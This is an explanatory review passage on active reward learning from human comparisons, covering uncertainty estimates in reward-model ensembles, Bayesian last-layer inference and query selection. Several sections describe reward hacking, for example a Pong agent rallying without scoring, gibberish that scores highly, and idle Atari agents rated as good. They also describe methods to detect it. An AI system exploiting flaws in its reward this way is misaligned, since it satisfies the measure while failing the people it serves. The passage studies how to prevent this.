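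*Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues, 2021) presents a method based on this idea. In its example, a robot collects food for a person and can take only four steps. It doesn't know how much the person likes the cherry, the pear, the apple or the corn. Only two routes could be best. Both pass the cherry and neither passes the pear, so those two ratings can't affect the decision. The robot needs to ask only two questions instead of four, one about the apple and one about the corn.

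The general method repeats these steps:

1. Draw reward functions from the posterior and find a good policy for each. These are the candidate policies.
2. Pick the two candidates whose difference in total reward is most uncertain.
3. Ask the question that provides the most information about that difference.
4. Update the posterior with the answer.

Step 3 distinguishes the method from ordinary information gain, which would count any knowledge about the reward as useful, and from Zhao and Jun's learner, which asks most of its questions about the closest pair. If two policies earn nearly the same reward, Lindner and colleagues see little point in finding out which is better.

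In tests of the method, two simulated robots had to move down a corridor and stop at a target. A simulated expert rated short clips of their behaviour. The table shows the regret after 20 ratings, which is how much less reward the learned policy earned than the best policy.

| How the learner chose clips | Swimming robot | Four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 11.8 | 15 |
| Information gain about the reward | 13.3 | 17.2 |
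| Information Directed Reward Learning | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| The same, with candidate policies computed only once | 7.6 | 12 |

This is a large reduction, but the true reward was linear in a set of features, and a numerical rating can carry more than one bit. In a driving simulation that used comparisons, the method's advantage over information gain was small. The method learned the parts of the reward function that mattered in one environment, but not necessarily a more accurate function overall. Lindner and colleagues warn that such a reward may generalise poorly to another environment.

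With neural network rewards, the results were mixed. Lindner and colleagues approximated a posterior over the last layer only and used 1,400 simulated comparisons for each of several standard robot tasks. On average, their method learned good policies faster than choosing queries at random or by information gain. It was clearly better on a hopping robot, about equal on a walking one and worse than random choice on a running one. It took about 80 hours on a graphics card, compared with 20 for the alternatives, because it had to keep training candidate policies.

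### Rewards that lead to the same behaviour

Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, avoid training candidate policies. The designer supplies a function f that measures how similar two reward functions are in the respects that matter, for instance whether they rank a set of trajectories the same way. The learner then picks the question after which two random draws from the posterior would be most similar on average. The score of a question is

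Σ over answers E[P(answer | w) × P(answer | w′) × f(w, w′)] / P(answer),

where w and w′ are independent draws from the current posterior. The learner can use the same draws to score every question.

Suppose four reward functions for a car are equally likely. Two lead the car to overtake and two lead it to stay in lane. Let the similarity f of two reward functions be 1 if they lead to the same action and 0 otherwise, so two random draws have an average similarity of 0.5. One question distinguishes the two reward functions within each group, and the person always answers it correctly. The answer provides a full bit, but the average similarity stays at 0.5 because the learner still doesn't know whether to overtake. Another question distinguishes the two groups, but the person answers it correctly only 80% of the time. The answer provides 0.28 bits and raises the average similarity to 0.68.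 A learner that maximizes information gain would choose the first question, even though only the second helps it decide whether to overtake.

Ellis and colleagues tested three versions of f on three problems where the learner asks questions in one setting and uses the reward in another. The first was an artificial problem with 15 features. The second was a feeding task in which the learner asked about one robot arm and used the reward on a different one. The third was a writing task in which it asked about comments from a veterinary forum and then judged comments from a philosophy forum. Their method beat information gain on all three problems, by up to 85% on their measures of how well the learned reward matched the true one, though this doesn't mean it needed 85% fewer questions. The answers were simulated too, and about 95% of them agreed with the true reward.

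The reward models in these experiments were small, either weighted sums of features or the position where a patient wants the spoon. Ellis and colleagues leave deep networks to future work. Both their method and Information Directed Reward Learning first draw reward functions from a posterior, so they depend on the sampler as much as methods based on information gain do. With a default prior over network weights, the sampled functions may also disagree about nearly everything, and a few answers will not narrow them down.

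## The unreliable uncertainty estimates of deep reward models

Most researchers who use neural network rewards fit one network, or a few, by gradient descent rather than trying to sample the posterior. They then estimate uncertainty from some by-product of training that takes little extra compute. These estimates carry some information about where the learned reward is wrong, but often too little to choose the next question to ask a person.

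### How gradient descent fits a reward network

Training starts from random parameters and a set of answered queries. For each query, the network scores both trajectories, and the Bradley–Terry model turns the difference into a probability P for the option that the person chose. The loss for that answer is

loss = −log P,

which is zero when P is 1 and grows as P falls. Gradient descent adds up the losses over all the answers and nudges every parameter in the direction that lowers the total.

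With β = 1, the slope of the loss is −(1 − P) with respect to the chosen trajectory's reward and 1 − P with respect to the rejected one's. Training on an answer therefore pushes the chosen trajectory's reward up and the rejected one's down, more strongly when the network gave that answer a lower probability. The size of the slope is 0.1 for an answer the network gave 90%, and 0.8 for one it gave 20%.

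Training stops at a single setting of the parameters, where the pushes balance. Researchers usually add a penalty for large parameters. With this penalty, the loss is lowest where the posterior under a normal prior is highest, so gradient descent ends near the top of one of the posterior's peaks. It returns only the parameters there, with no information about how wide the peak is or whether there are others.

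The network still outputs a probability for every query, but a prediction of 50% could mean either that the person is indifferent or that the network hasn't learned which option they prefer, as in the example of the tea-drinking colleagues.

A reward model can also make confident predictions where it has no data. The two-unit network for a passenger who likes moderate speeds computed R = −10 × |speed − 0.5|, and the passenger's answers covered speeds from 0.2 to 0.8. At speeds of 2 and 3, far outside that range, the network's rewards are −15 and −25, so it is 99.995% confident that the passenger prefers the slower one. The passenger may well agree, but the confidence comes from extending a straight line beyond the speeds the answers covered.

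### Reading uncertainty from disagreement

The usual remedy is to train an ensemble of networks on the same task from different random starting points, sometimes giving each a different random sample of the answers. The networks should agree on the rewards that the answers determine and differ on the rest. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) reports that different starting points were enough to produce a diverse set of reward functions.

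*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) explains that disagreement within the ensemble takes the place of epistemic uncertainty when a learner has no explicit posterior. The learner can treat the networks as if they were posterior samples and put their predictions into the formula for information gain. The table shows this calculation for three networks and three invented queries.

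| Query | Predicted chance of choosing A | Average | Variance | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two equally good trajectories | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Unfamiliar pair, networks extrapolate differently | 0.95, 0.50, 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.135 | 0.48 |
| Unfamiliar pair, networks extrapolate alike | 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 | 0 |

A single network that predicts 0.50 can't distinguish the first query from the second, but the ensemble can. The third query is the dangerous one because, if the person would actually choose B, all three networks are wrong and their predictions don't reveal the error.

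Such shared mistakes are likely because the networks share the same answers, inputs, architecture and training method. For example, several networks trained on the comparisons from Tien and colleagues' feeding task could easily all have learned to reward pushing the spoon past the mouth. If the inputs omit something the person cares about, every network's reward omits it too.

Dropout takes less computation because it needs only one network. The computer randomly switches off some hidden units at each training step. To estimate uncertainty, it keeps doing this after training while it scores the same trajectory many times, then measures how much the scores vary. *Active Reward Modelling for Agent Alignment* (Clarke, 2019) cites a proof that this approximates variational inference.

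The proof doesn't guarantee a useful spread. Suppose the last layer adds up contributions c₁, c₂ and so on from its hidden units. Dropout removes each with probability p and scales up the rest to keep the average the same. The variance of the reward is then

p / (1 − p) × (c₁² + c₂² + …).

With p = 0.5, a reward of 6.4 has a standard deviation of 0.8 if it is the sum of 64 contributions of 0.1, and 3.2 if it is the sum of four contributions of 1.6. The number of answers doesn't appear in the formula and affects the standard deviation only through the weights that training produces.

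Comparisons reveal only differences in reward, so each network in an ensemble can learn a different overall level. Suppose three networks give A and B rewards of 1 and 0, 11 and 10, and −9 and −10. All three predict that the person prefers A with probability 73%, yet the standard deviation of each reward across the networks is 10. A learner that measures disagreement in the rewards will greatly overestimate the uncertainty about this preference, on which the networks agree. Yang, Stante and colleagues (2026), in *RewardUQ*, add a penalty that keeps rewards centred on zero, and note that practitioners often overlook this step.

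### Choosing video clips by disagreement

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) showed that comparisons could train neural network rewards for much harder tasks than those in earlier work. A person compared clips one to two seconds long while the agent kept practising. Agents trained with 700 answers per task nearly matched agents trained on the true reward on eight simulated robot tasks. Atari games took thousands of answers. A one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 answers, which took less than an hour to give.

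The robots' reward networks had two hidden layers of 64 units, like the walking robot's network in the earlier calculations. So gradient descent can produce useful behaviour from far fewer human answers than the network has parameters, without computing a posterior.

Christiano and colleagues trained three such networks, each on a random resample of the answers, and averaged their normalised rewards. They also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which caps every predicted probability at 95%. To choose questions, the learner went through three steps:

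1. Draw ten times as many pairs of clips as the person will see.
2. Have each network predict which clip the person prefers in each pair.
3. Show the person the pairs with the highest variance between the predictions.

Christiano and colleagues called this a crude approximation and found that it performed worse than random choice in some tasks. Gleave and Irving count an improvement in around three quarters of the robot and Atari tasks.

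Human error can't explain those failures, because in this comparison a program answered every query from the task's true reward and never made a mistake. Some of the failures may be due to chance, since each result averages only five runs for the robots and three for the games.

The variance rule also differs from information gain. If two networks predict 0.4 and 0.6 for one query, and 0.8 and 1.0 for another, the variance is 0.01 both times, so the variance rule ranks the queries equally. The information gain is about 0.03 bits for the first query and 0.11 bits for the second, because on the second query one network is certain of the answer and the other isn't.

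Ibarz and colleagues dropped the rule in follow-up work in 2018 and chose clips at random. Clarke then investigated the mixed results in a master's thesis at Oxford and listed seven possible causes. Several are unrelated to the quality of the uncertainty estimates. For example, the original learner selected up to 500 queries at once, so many of them may have been nearly identical. It also kept training the same networks as answers came in, which gave early answers more influence than late ones.

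Clarke concluded that success depended mostly on how many answers it took to learn a good reward and how often the agent produced informative behaviour. If a few dozen random questions are enough, the ensemble has little time to become informative before the reward is learned. Informative behaviour can also be too rare to appear among the candidate queries. Suppose one clip in 1,000 shows something the person needs to judge, and the learner picks 10 queries from 100 candidate pairs. There is only an 18% chance that any of the 200 clips shows it, and if none does, no acquisition function can select it.

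### Gleave and Irving's test on summaries

Language models seemed a good place to try again, because human comparisons of text are slow to collect. Gleave and Irving built ensembles from a pretrained language model. Each member began as a copy of this model with a randomly initialised last layer that output a reward, and training adjusted every layer. To make the members differ more, each was trained on a random half of the comparisons, with double weight.

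The learner chose from existing human comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. It drew 16 comparisons at random, selected one, saw the person's answer, and repeated this until it had 4,096 answers. Gleave and Irving tried three rules for selecting:

- **Uncertainty sampling** takes the comparison whose predicted probability is closest to 50%.
- **Maximum variance** takes the comparison on which the members disagree most, as Christiano and colleagues did.
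- **Thompson sampling** picks a member at random and takes the comparison to which that member assigns the highest reward.

None of the querying rules did significantly better than choosing at random. This was true after both 1,024 and 4,096 answers, and for summaries of both Reddit posts and news articles. The querying test used only the 417-million-parameter model, with five training runs per rule.

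Even after training on all 92,858 comparisons, the same model agreed with the human labellers only 62% of the time, give or take 3 points, while guessing would achieve 50%. Better questions could therefore probably add at most a few points of accuracy, and five runs might not detect a gain that small.

### How well disagreement tracked error

A second experiment avoids this problem by testing the uncertainty estimates directly. The learner might have failed because its estimates were bad, because it used good estimates badly, or because all the comparisons were about equally informative. To separate these explanations, Gleave and Irving replaced the human labellers with a reward model trained on the full dataset. They sampled new answers from its predicted probabilities and trained ensembles on part of this artificial data.

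The true probability of each answer was now known, so they could measure the ensemble's error on each comparison exactly. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. They ranked the comparisons separately by error and by the variance between members, and computed the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rankings are identical, and 0 would mean that disagreement between members doesn't help predict which comparisons have larger errors.

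The correlation ranged from about 0.25 with 3 members to 0.36 with 42. It also rose modestly with model size, which Gleave and Irving varied from 117 million to 1.3 billion parameters. Giving each member a different half of the data made no significant difference.

If disagreement and error roughly follow a joint normal distribution, a correlation of 0.36 means that, of two randomly chosen comparisons, the one with more disagreement also has the larger error about 62% of the time. With a correlation of 0.25, the figure is 58%. A learner that relies on such a signal will choose only slightly better than chance.

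The poor correlation is compatible with the same models' total probabilities being well calibrated. On this dataset, the noise in people's answers varies a lot between comparisons and is often large enough to obscure the epistemic uncertainty. Gleave and Irving suspect that uncertainty sampling failed because this noise led it to favour the comparisons on which people are most divided.

### Why the members were too alike

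Gleave and Irving attribute the weak correlation to shared pretraining. All the ensemble members start from the same language model, and training on a few thousand comparisons changes them only slightly. If that model represents supported and unsupported claims in a summary in much the same way, every member will start with that weakness.

They conjecture that a reward model must stay close to its pretrained starting point to learn from few answers, but that staying close makes the ensemble members too similar for their disagreement to tell us much about their uncertainty. If so, pretraining and active querying, the two main ways to save human effort, work against each other. They suggest pretraining several smaller language models separately, or building uncertainty into pretraining.

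This explanation is plausible but untested. Gleave and Irving leave to future work a comparison of their ensembles with ensembles of separately pretrained models. Some of their evidence also suggests that a larger ensemble might be a less drastic solution. The correlation was still rising with 42 members, and they speculate that thousands might be enough. They mention hypermodels, which generate the parameters of many networks from random noise, as a way to avoid storing every network.

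They list other caveats. They studied only one task, telling good summaries from bad ones. The documents cover a range of topics, but the task is narrow compared with open-ended conversation, so choosing comparisons at random may be fairly hard to beat. Their learner could only pick from existing comparisons, and a learner that wrote new pairs of summaries might find more informative comparisons. They also didn't try other ways of estimating uncertainty, such as dropout.

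On the other hand, the artificial labels probably made the second experiment easier than real use. They came from a trained reward model, so a similar network could in principle reproduce them, and misspecification was much less of a problem than it is with labels from people.

### Thirty language models and a judge

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest recent case for querying with ensembles. In the experiment, 30 language models each answer about 60,000 prompts. For each prompt, a reward model scores the answers, the learner selects two, and a large language model judges which is better. The judge is a model rather than a person to keep the experiment affordable.

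The reward model consists of a language model with frozen parameters and an ensemble of small networks, called heads, on top of it. Each head receives the same numerical summary of an answer and turns it into a reward. The mean of these rewards is the predicted reward, and their standard deviation is the uncertainty. Only the heads are trained after each batch, so updating the ensemble takes far less computation than retraining the copies in Gleave and Irving's experiment.

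Melikidze and colleagues then used each collection of comparisons to train a new reward model and to fine-tune a language model with direct preference optimization, which learns from comparisons without a separate reward model. The table gives the gains over the starting model, on scales from 0 to 1. The fine-tuning column averages four benchmarks, which cover mathematics, following instructions, truthfulness and general quality.

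| Method | Pair it selects | Gain from fine-tuning | Gain in reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Any two answers | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| InfoMax | The two whose comparison is most uncertain | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Double Thompson Sampling | Two answers that may be the best | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| Double Reversed Thompson Sampling | One that may be the best and one that may be the worst | 0.127 | 0.312 |
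| DeltaUCB | The two with the largest plausible gap in quality | 0.120 | 0.339 |
| MaxMin | The best and worst of all 30, according to the judge | 0.111 | 0.318 |
| DeltaQwen | Answers from a large and a small model of one family | 0.137 | 0.100 |

The two new methods, Double Reversed Thompson Sampling and DeltaUCB, clearly beat random selection in both columns. For fine-tuning, 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons selected by these methods worked better than 60,000 random ones. The reduction was smaller for reward models, which needed about 40,000 selected comparisons to match training on the full set. With two other fine-tuning algorithms, random selection did much better than with direct preference optimization, but only on large datasets.

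These gains are substantial but weak evidence that the ensemble's uncertainty estimates are reliable. InfoMax relies on uncertainty most directly, but it did worse than random selection at fine-tuning. Its reward model scored 0.019 higher than random selection's, just under the 0.02 that Melikidze and colleagues treat as significant.

Neither MaxMin nor DeltaQwen uses the ensemble, yet both did about as well at fine-tuning as the new methods, and MaxMin also matched them on reward models. All four methods tend to pair a good answer with a bad one. Melikidze and colleagues attribute the gains to these gaps in quality, which give a clearer training signal than a choice between two strong answers. The ensemble still saves the judge a lot of scoring, because MaxMin needs all 30 answers scored and the new methods need only two. But finding a good answer and a bad one mainly requires decent average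 predictions.

Comparison with a method that picked the pair with the largest gap in average predicted reward, regardless of disagreement, would show how much the uncertainty adds, but none of the nine methods they compare does this. Their results are scores for the models trained on each dataset, so they don't show whether the heads disagreed more where their predictions were wrong, which Gleave and Irving measured.

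The result is also somewhat at odds with choosing queries by information gain. If the learner is 98% sure which of two answers is better, the judge's reply can't provide more than 0.14 bits. A learner that maximizes information gain would therefore usually avoid such pairs, although they turned out to be good training data. One reason may be that Melikidze and colleagues collect data to train other models, whereas information gain measures what the learner itself learns. The case for information gain is stronger in robotics, where one person gives the answers and the learner uses them directly.

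### Checking the error bars

Yang and colleagues, from the same research group in Zurich, test the uncertainty estimates without the querying. They compare four kinds of reward model: an ensemble of heads on a frozen language model, an ensemble of small trainable add-ons to all its layers, dropout, and a Bayesian linear last layer. Each model gives every answer a range of plausible rewards. A prediction counts as confident if the ranges for the two answers being compared don't overlap.

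They want a model to be confident when it is right and not when it is wrong. Let W be the share of comparisons it gets right, C the share on which it is confident and right, and F the share on which it is confident and wrong. Their score is

C / [W + 0.2 × (1 − W)] − F / [(1 − W) + 0.2 × W].

Suppose two models each get 800 of 1,000 comparisons right and are confident in 400 of those correct answers. The first is also confident in 20 of its 200 wrong answers and scores 0.42. The second is confident in 100 of its 200 wrong answers and scores 0.20, although both models are equally accurate.

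No method was consistently best across datasets and model sizes. The Bayesian last layer scored highest in most settings but fell behind the ensemble of heads on one of the three training sets. The choice of starting model mattered more than the choice of method. Both methods that rely on a frozen language model did much better when they started from one already trained to judge answers. With a general-purpose starting model, they did worse than the two methods that adjust the rest of the network.

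This is some support for Gleave and Irving's concern about shared pretraining. Heads on a frozen model can weigh its features differently, but they all use the same features, so poor features affect every head. The specialised starting models had already learned from about 26 million comparisons, so we can infer little from their success about learning a reward from scratch with a few dozen.

Yang and colleagues also report good calibration for all four methods, including for the upper and lower limits on each predicted probability. But the test of the limits is lenient because it counts an error only if the observed frequency falls outside them, so a model that always gave limits of 0% and 100% would have zero error. They also required low calibration error on a validation set when choosing each model's settings.

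They deliberately did not test whether better scores lead to better questions or better behaviour. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (Cercola, Capretti and Formentin, 2025) does choose questions with the simplest Bayesian option, a posterior over the last layer alone.

### Questions wasted on noise

Bad uncertainty estimates do the most harm when the learner can ask only a few questions. Suppose a network predicts a 50% preference for many pairs, of which nine in ten are near-ties and the rest are pairs it has too little data to predict. A learner that can't distinguish the two kinds and has 15 questions will use about 13 or 14 of them on near-ties. The person will find these hard to answer, and the answers will be close to random.

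Measuring disagreement doesn't always prevent this. InfoMax computes the highest and lowest plausible probability that one answer beats the other and picks the pair with the widest range. Suppose the predicted difference in reward could be off by 1 in either direction. If the prediction is 0, the probability ranges from 27% to 73%, a width of 46 points. If the prediction is 3, it ranges from 88% to 98%, a width of 10 points. When two pairs have equally uncertain reward differences, InfoMax therefore picks the one whose predicted rewards are closer, where noise has the most influence on the answer. This may partly explain its poor results.

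### Policies that exploit unflagged errors

Mistakes in the reward also affect what the agent does, because training searches for behaviour with high predicted reward. If 1,000 trajectories have the same true reward and the reward model's errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the trajectory with the highest predicted reward will be overrated by about 3.2 on average. The agent gains nothing by choosing it, and in practice the overrated behaviour is often worse than the alternatives.

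When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons for the video game Pong at the start of training, the reward model learned only part of the goal. The agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to score, and kept up the same rally indefinitely. Gleave and Irving note that optimising a language model against a learned reward can produce gibberish that scores highly. The usual safeguard penalises the language model for moving away from its original behaviour, but this also limits how much it can improve where the reward is correct.

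A reliable uncertainty estimate would allow a more selective penalty. Suppose one trajectory has a predicted and true reward of 5, and another has a predicted reward of 8 but a true reward of 0. The networks' predictions have a standard deviation of 0.5 for the first and 4 for the second. Subtracting the standard deviation gives scores of 4.5 and 4, so the agent correctly chooses the first. But if the networks all make the same mistake about the second trajectory, and their standard deviation there is also 0.5, its score is 7.5 and the agent chooses it. The penalty therefore fails on errors that the networks share. Eisenstein and colleagues, in a 2024 paper that Yang and colleagues cite, state in the title that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate" this kind of exploitation.

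As a simpler defence, Christiano and colleagues kept asking a person about the agent's latest behaviour throughout training. When the agent finds a way to exploit the reward, the person soon sees clips of it, even if no network flags them as uncertain. This works when the person gives hundreds or thousands of answers. In the robot tasks, a quarter of the answers went to clips from an untrained agent before learning began. If the person gave only 15 answers, the same split would leave about 11 to catch every exploit the agent later discovers.

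## Bayesian inference over the last layer of a trained network

The simplest way to get both learned features and a posterior is to train a network by gradient descent, freeze every layer except the last, and run Bayesian inference only over the weights that turn the last hidden layer into a reward. Gradient descent can find useful features in raw input, so nobody has to supply them, but it doesn't produce a posterior. Bayesian inference over the last layer provides one, and it works well when there are only a few linear weights.

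### Why freezing restores the single peak

The outputs of the last hidden layer take the place of hand-picked features. If φ(s) is the list of those outputs in state s, then

R(trajectory) = w·Φ,

where Φ is the sum of φ(s) over the states in the trajectory. This is the linear reward again, so the likelihood of each answer is log-concave in w, and a log-concave prior gives a posterior with one peak. In the walking robot's network, only 64 of the 5,377 parameters still need a posterior, plus an output bias that cancels when two trajectories have the same length. The covariance matrix shrinks from about 29 million entries to 4,096.

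In the two-unit network for moderate speeds, freezing the hidden units removes the extra peaks because the units can no longer swap places. One output weight always applies to high speeds and the other to low speeds. The reward can still rise and then fall with speed, because it is linear in the weights, not in the speed.

With so few weights, the Laplace approximation is practical too. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* applies it to a last layer of about 512 parameters on a frozen language model, after ordinary training has finished. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the same kind of posterior, a normal distribution centred on the trained weights with covariance H⁻¹. For the Bradley–Terry model,

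H = λI + Σ p(1 − p) ψψᵀ,

where λ is the strength of the prior, the sum runs over the answers so far, ψ is the feature difference in each query and p is the predicted probability of the answer. For a new query, the variance of the predicted reward difference is ψᵀH⁻¹ψ.

### Bayesian Reward Extrapolation

Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, used last-layer inference to learn rewards for Atari games from the screen. Their method is called Bayesian Reward Extrapolation, or Bayesian REX. Its network takes four consecutive greyscale screens, or 28,224 pixel values, and reduces them to 64 features. They trained it on five tasks at once:

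- Predict the action that led from one state to the next.
- Predict the next state from the current features and the action.
- Predict how many steps separate two states in the same demonstration.
- Reconstruct the screens from the features.
- Predict which of two demonstration snippets comes from the higher-ranked demonstration.

Only the last task uses preferences. The others make the features retain different information, such as the player's own movements or long-term progress through the game.

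Each game had twelve demonstrations, which came from partly trained agents. Brown and colleagues ranked them by the true game score and hid the score from the network. A ranking of twelve contains 66 pairs, and the likelihood of a set of weights is the product of the 66 Bradley–Terry probabilities. The learner then samples the posterior as follows:

1. Pass each demonstration through the frozen network once and store its 64 feature sums.
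2. Propose a small random change to the weights and rescale them to length 1.
3. Multiply the proposed weights by the stored sums to get twelve total rewards, and compute the likelihood.
4. Accept or reject the proposal by the Metropolis–Hastings rule.

Computing the total rewards in step 3 takes 12 × 64 = 768 multiplications. If a proposal could change every layer, the learner would have to pass every frame through the network again for each proposal. With 1,000 frames per demonstration, 100,000 proposals would take 1.2 billion passes instead of 12,000.

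Brown and colleagues drew 100,000 samples in about five minutes on a laptop, without its GPU. Standard Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning would have needed more than ten hours of agent training on a GPU to draw one sample. Zhou and Biyik later used last-layer MCMC as a baseline.

The rescaling in step 2 slightly weakens the argument about peaks. Vectors of length 1 form the surface of a sphere, where a log-concave function can have two peaks. For example, if a person's answers cancel out, two opposite weight vectors may fit equally well.

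The 66 comparisons also provide less information than 66 independent answers. Twelve demonstrations have 12 factorial possible orders, so a ranking contains at most 29 bits, and a person could produce it with about 30 comparisons. The likelihood treats the pairs as independent, even though one misplaced demonstration could affect up to eleven of them. The rankings in these experiments contained no mistakes. Determining the direction of 64 weights to the precision used earlier for four weights would take about 209 bits, so most of the posterior's shape must come from the prior.

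Comparisons can also be less informative than good demonstrations. On small grids with four known features, Brown and colleagues compared ranked random trajectories with the same number of optimal demonstrations. With two of each, the policy learned from the ranking earned 1.78 less reward than the best policy, while the one learned from the demonstrations earned 0.04 less. With ten of each, both earned about 0.02 less.

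### What the posterior added on Atari

Brown and colleagues trained one agent on the average reward over the posterior and another on the single most probable reward. The table compares their scores with those of T-REX, an earlier method that learns a point estimate of the reward from the same demonstrations.

| Game | Best demonstration | Average reward | Most probable reward | T-REX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
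| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 5,505 | 5,870 | 3,336 |
| Breakout | 32 | 391 | 393 | 221 |
| Enduro | 84 | 488 | 135 | 587 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 735 | 606 | 747 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,119 | 961 | 1,033 |

All the Bayesian REX agents beat the best demonstration, and those trained on the average reward beat T-REX in three of the five games. T-REX has a different training procedure, though, so this doesn't isolate the value of the posterior. The comparison between the two Bayesian REX agents is better for that. Averaging helped a lot in Enduro, helped somewhat in two other games and made little difference in the remaining two. (An appendix swaps the two columns, but separate evaluations of the Enduro and Breakout agents agree with the version here.)

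How the features were trained mattered at least as much. When Brown and colleagues left out the task that uses the ranking, the agents scored below 200 in Beam Rider and zero in Enduro. With only that task, they scored about 3,800 to 4,300 in Beam Rider and more than 470 in Enduro. Training without the ranking was therefore not enough to learn the right features for every game.

### Putting a lower bound on a policy

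A posterior can also help judge a policy before anyone relies on it. Since the reward is linear in the features, a policy's expected total reward under weights w is w·Φ_π, where Φ_π contains the policy's average total for each feature. Brown and colleagues estimate Φ_π from 100 games and multiply it by every sampled weight vector, so they don't need to run the policy again for each reward function. This gives a distribution of predicted returns. They use its 5th percentile as a lower bound, which the true return should exceed with 95% probability.

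They tested this on agents of different quality and on one that never presses a button. The agent that does nothing scores zero, but in some games it survives until the emulator times out after about 100,000 frames.

| Game | Agent | Average predicted return | 5th percentile | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | Weakest trained agent | 17 | 8 | 481 |
| Beam Rider | Strongest trained agent | 58 | 32 | 2,587 |
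| Beam Rider | Does nothing | 103 | −1,557 | 0 |
| Seaquest | Weakest trained agent | 24 | 11 | 339 |
| Seaquest | Strongest trained agent | 56 | 25 | 888 |
| Seaquest | Does nothing | 2,472 | 843 | 0 |

In Beam Rider, the idle agent ranks first by average prediction, but its lower bound shows that it is very risky. Brown (2025), in *Leveraging Human Input to Enable Robust, Interactive, and Aligned AI Systems*, calls this method the first practical approach to detecting reward hacking automatically. It failed completely in Seaquest, where the idle agent's lower bound was more than 30 times that of the strongest trained agent.

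Adding one ranked demonstration of doing nothing and sampling again lowered the bound in Seaquest to −578. The frozen features could therefore distinguish idling from playing, and the error was in the posterior over the weights. The prior may have contributed, because it required the lowest-ranked demonstration to have a non-negative return, which favours rewards for staying alive. The correction also depended on someone suspecting that idling was a problem.

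An ensemble of five fully trained T-REX networks correctly gave the idle Seaquest agent a very low return. But it also ranked the three better agents below the weakest one, so it may simply have penalised long games.

The bound was also misleading for an optimised agent. Over 2,000 steps of Beam Rider, an agent trained on the Bayesian REX reward had a lower bound of 38 and a true score of 649, while one trained on the true score had a lower bound of 20 and a true score of 2,135. An agent that searches for high predicted reward can find behaviour for which nearly all the sampled rewards are too high.

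### Choosing comparisons by experimental design

Language models already turn text into useful features, which makes them natural candidates for last-layer inference. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, choose comparisons of their answers with D-optimality, a criterion from classical experimental design. It selects the batch that maximises the determinant of

Σ p(1 − p) ψψᵀ.

This is the same sum as in H, taken over the candidate batch. A "past-aware" version also includes earlier answers. A larger determinant means a smaller volume of plausible weights, so for a normal posterior the criterion is closely related to information gain. If s² is the current variance of the predicted reward difference, one answer reduces the entropy by about

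½ log₂(1 + p(1 − p)s²) bits.

A query with s² = 4 and p = 0.5 provides about 0.5 bits of information. If p is 0.95 instead, it provides 0.13 bits. If p is 0.5 but s² is only 0.1, it provides 0.02 bits. The criterion therefore avoids both predictable answers and well-understood near-ties, while uncertainty sampling would rank the last query as highly as the first.

Shen and colleagues tested eight ways of choosing comparisons on two datasets, with embeddings from three language models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. An embedding is the list of numbers by which a model represents a text. The reward model was a small network with three hidden layers that took these embeddings as input. In each round, they drew 500 prompts with ten responses each and selected between 125 and 1,000 of the 22,500 possible comparisons.

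The two D-optimal versions learned faster and more consistently than the alternatives, including BatchBALD, a method that estimates information gain for whole batches. Smaller batches worked better. Shen and colleagues report the gains as learning curves over five runs per setting and give no overall number for how many labels the method saves. They suggest that a full Bayesian treatment did worse because it also had to account for uncertainty in the earlier layers.

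The evidence for using this with people is weaker, because existing reward models supplied all the answers. Even the smallest batch is about eight times the 15 answers each person gave in Bıyık's studies. Shen and colleagues also retrained every layer of the small network after each round, so the features they used to choose a batch were out of date once its answers arrived. They say the approach relies on a well-trained embedding.

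### Shared rewards and a few coefficients per user

A reward model trained on everyone's answers can hide disagreements between users. In an example from *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026), one user prefers a formal response and another prefers a casual one. A shared reward gives both responses about the same score, so it reflects neither user's preference.

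Reward factorization gives each user a separate last layer over shared features, called base rewards:

R_user = λ₁ × base reward₁ + λ₂ × base reward₂ + …

Many people's answers determine the base rewards, and a new user's answers determine only the coefficients λ₁, λ₂ and so on. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) use six or eight base rewards in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*. They arrange the training answers in a table with a row for each user and a column for each pair of responses, then look for a few patterns that combine to produce every row.

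Finding the base rewards and coefficients together is hard because the problem has many local optima. For instance, doubling the base rewards and halving the coefficients leaves every prediction unchanged. Shenfeld and colleagues reduce the instability by starting from a standard matrix decomposition and penalizing large coefficients. Once they fix the base rewards, fitting a new user's coefficients is ordinary logistic regression, which has a single optimum.

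They then ask the question with the largest ψᵀH⁻¹ψ. They describe the uncertainty as a confidence set around a point estimate, but the penalty on the coefficients acts like a normal prior, so H⁻¹ is also the covariance of a Laplace posterior. In simulations, 15 questions chosen this way did as well as more than 40 chosen at random. The table shows how often a simulated judge preferred the personalised responses to those of the original model.

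| Method | 5 answers | 10 answers | 20 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward factorization | 77% | 83% | 85% |
| Variational Preference Learning | 78% | 80% | 80% |
| Pluralistic Alignment | 56% | 59% | 61% |

Variational Preference Learning uses a network to convert a user's answers into a short list of numbers that describes the user. Pluralistic Alignment represents each user as a point and rewards responses close to it. Reward factorization performed about as well as Variational Preference Learning with five answers, and improved more with more answers.

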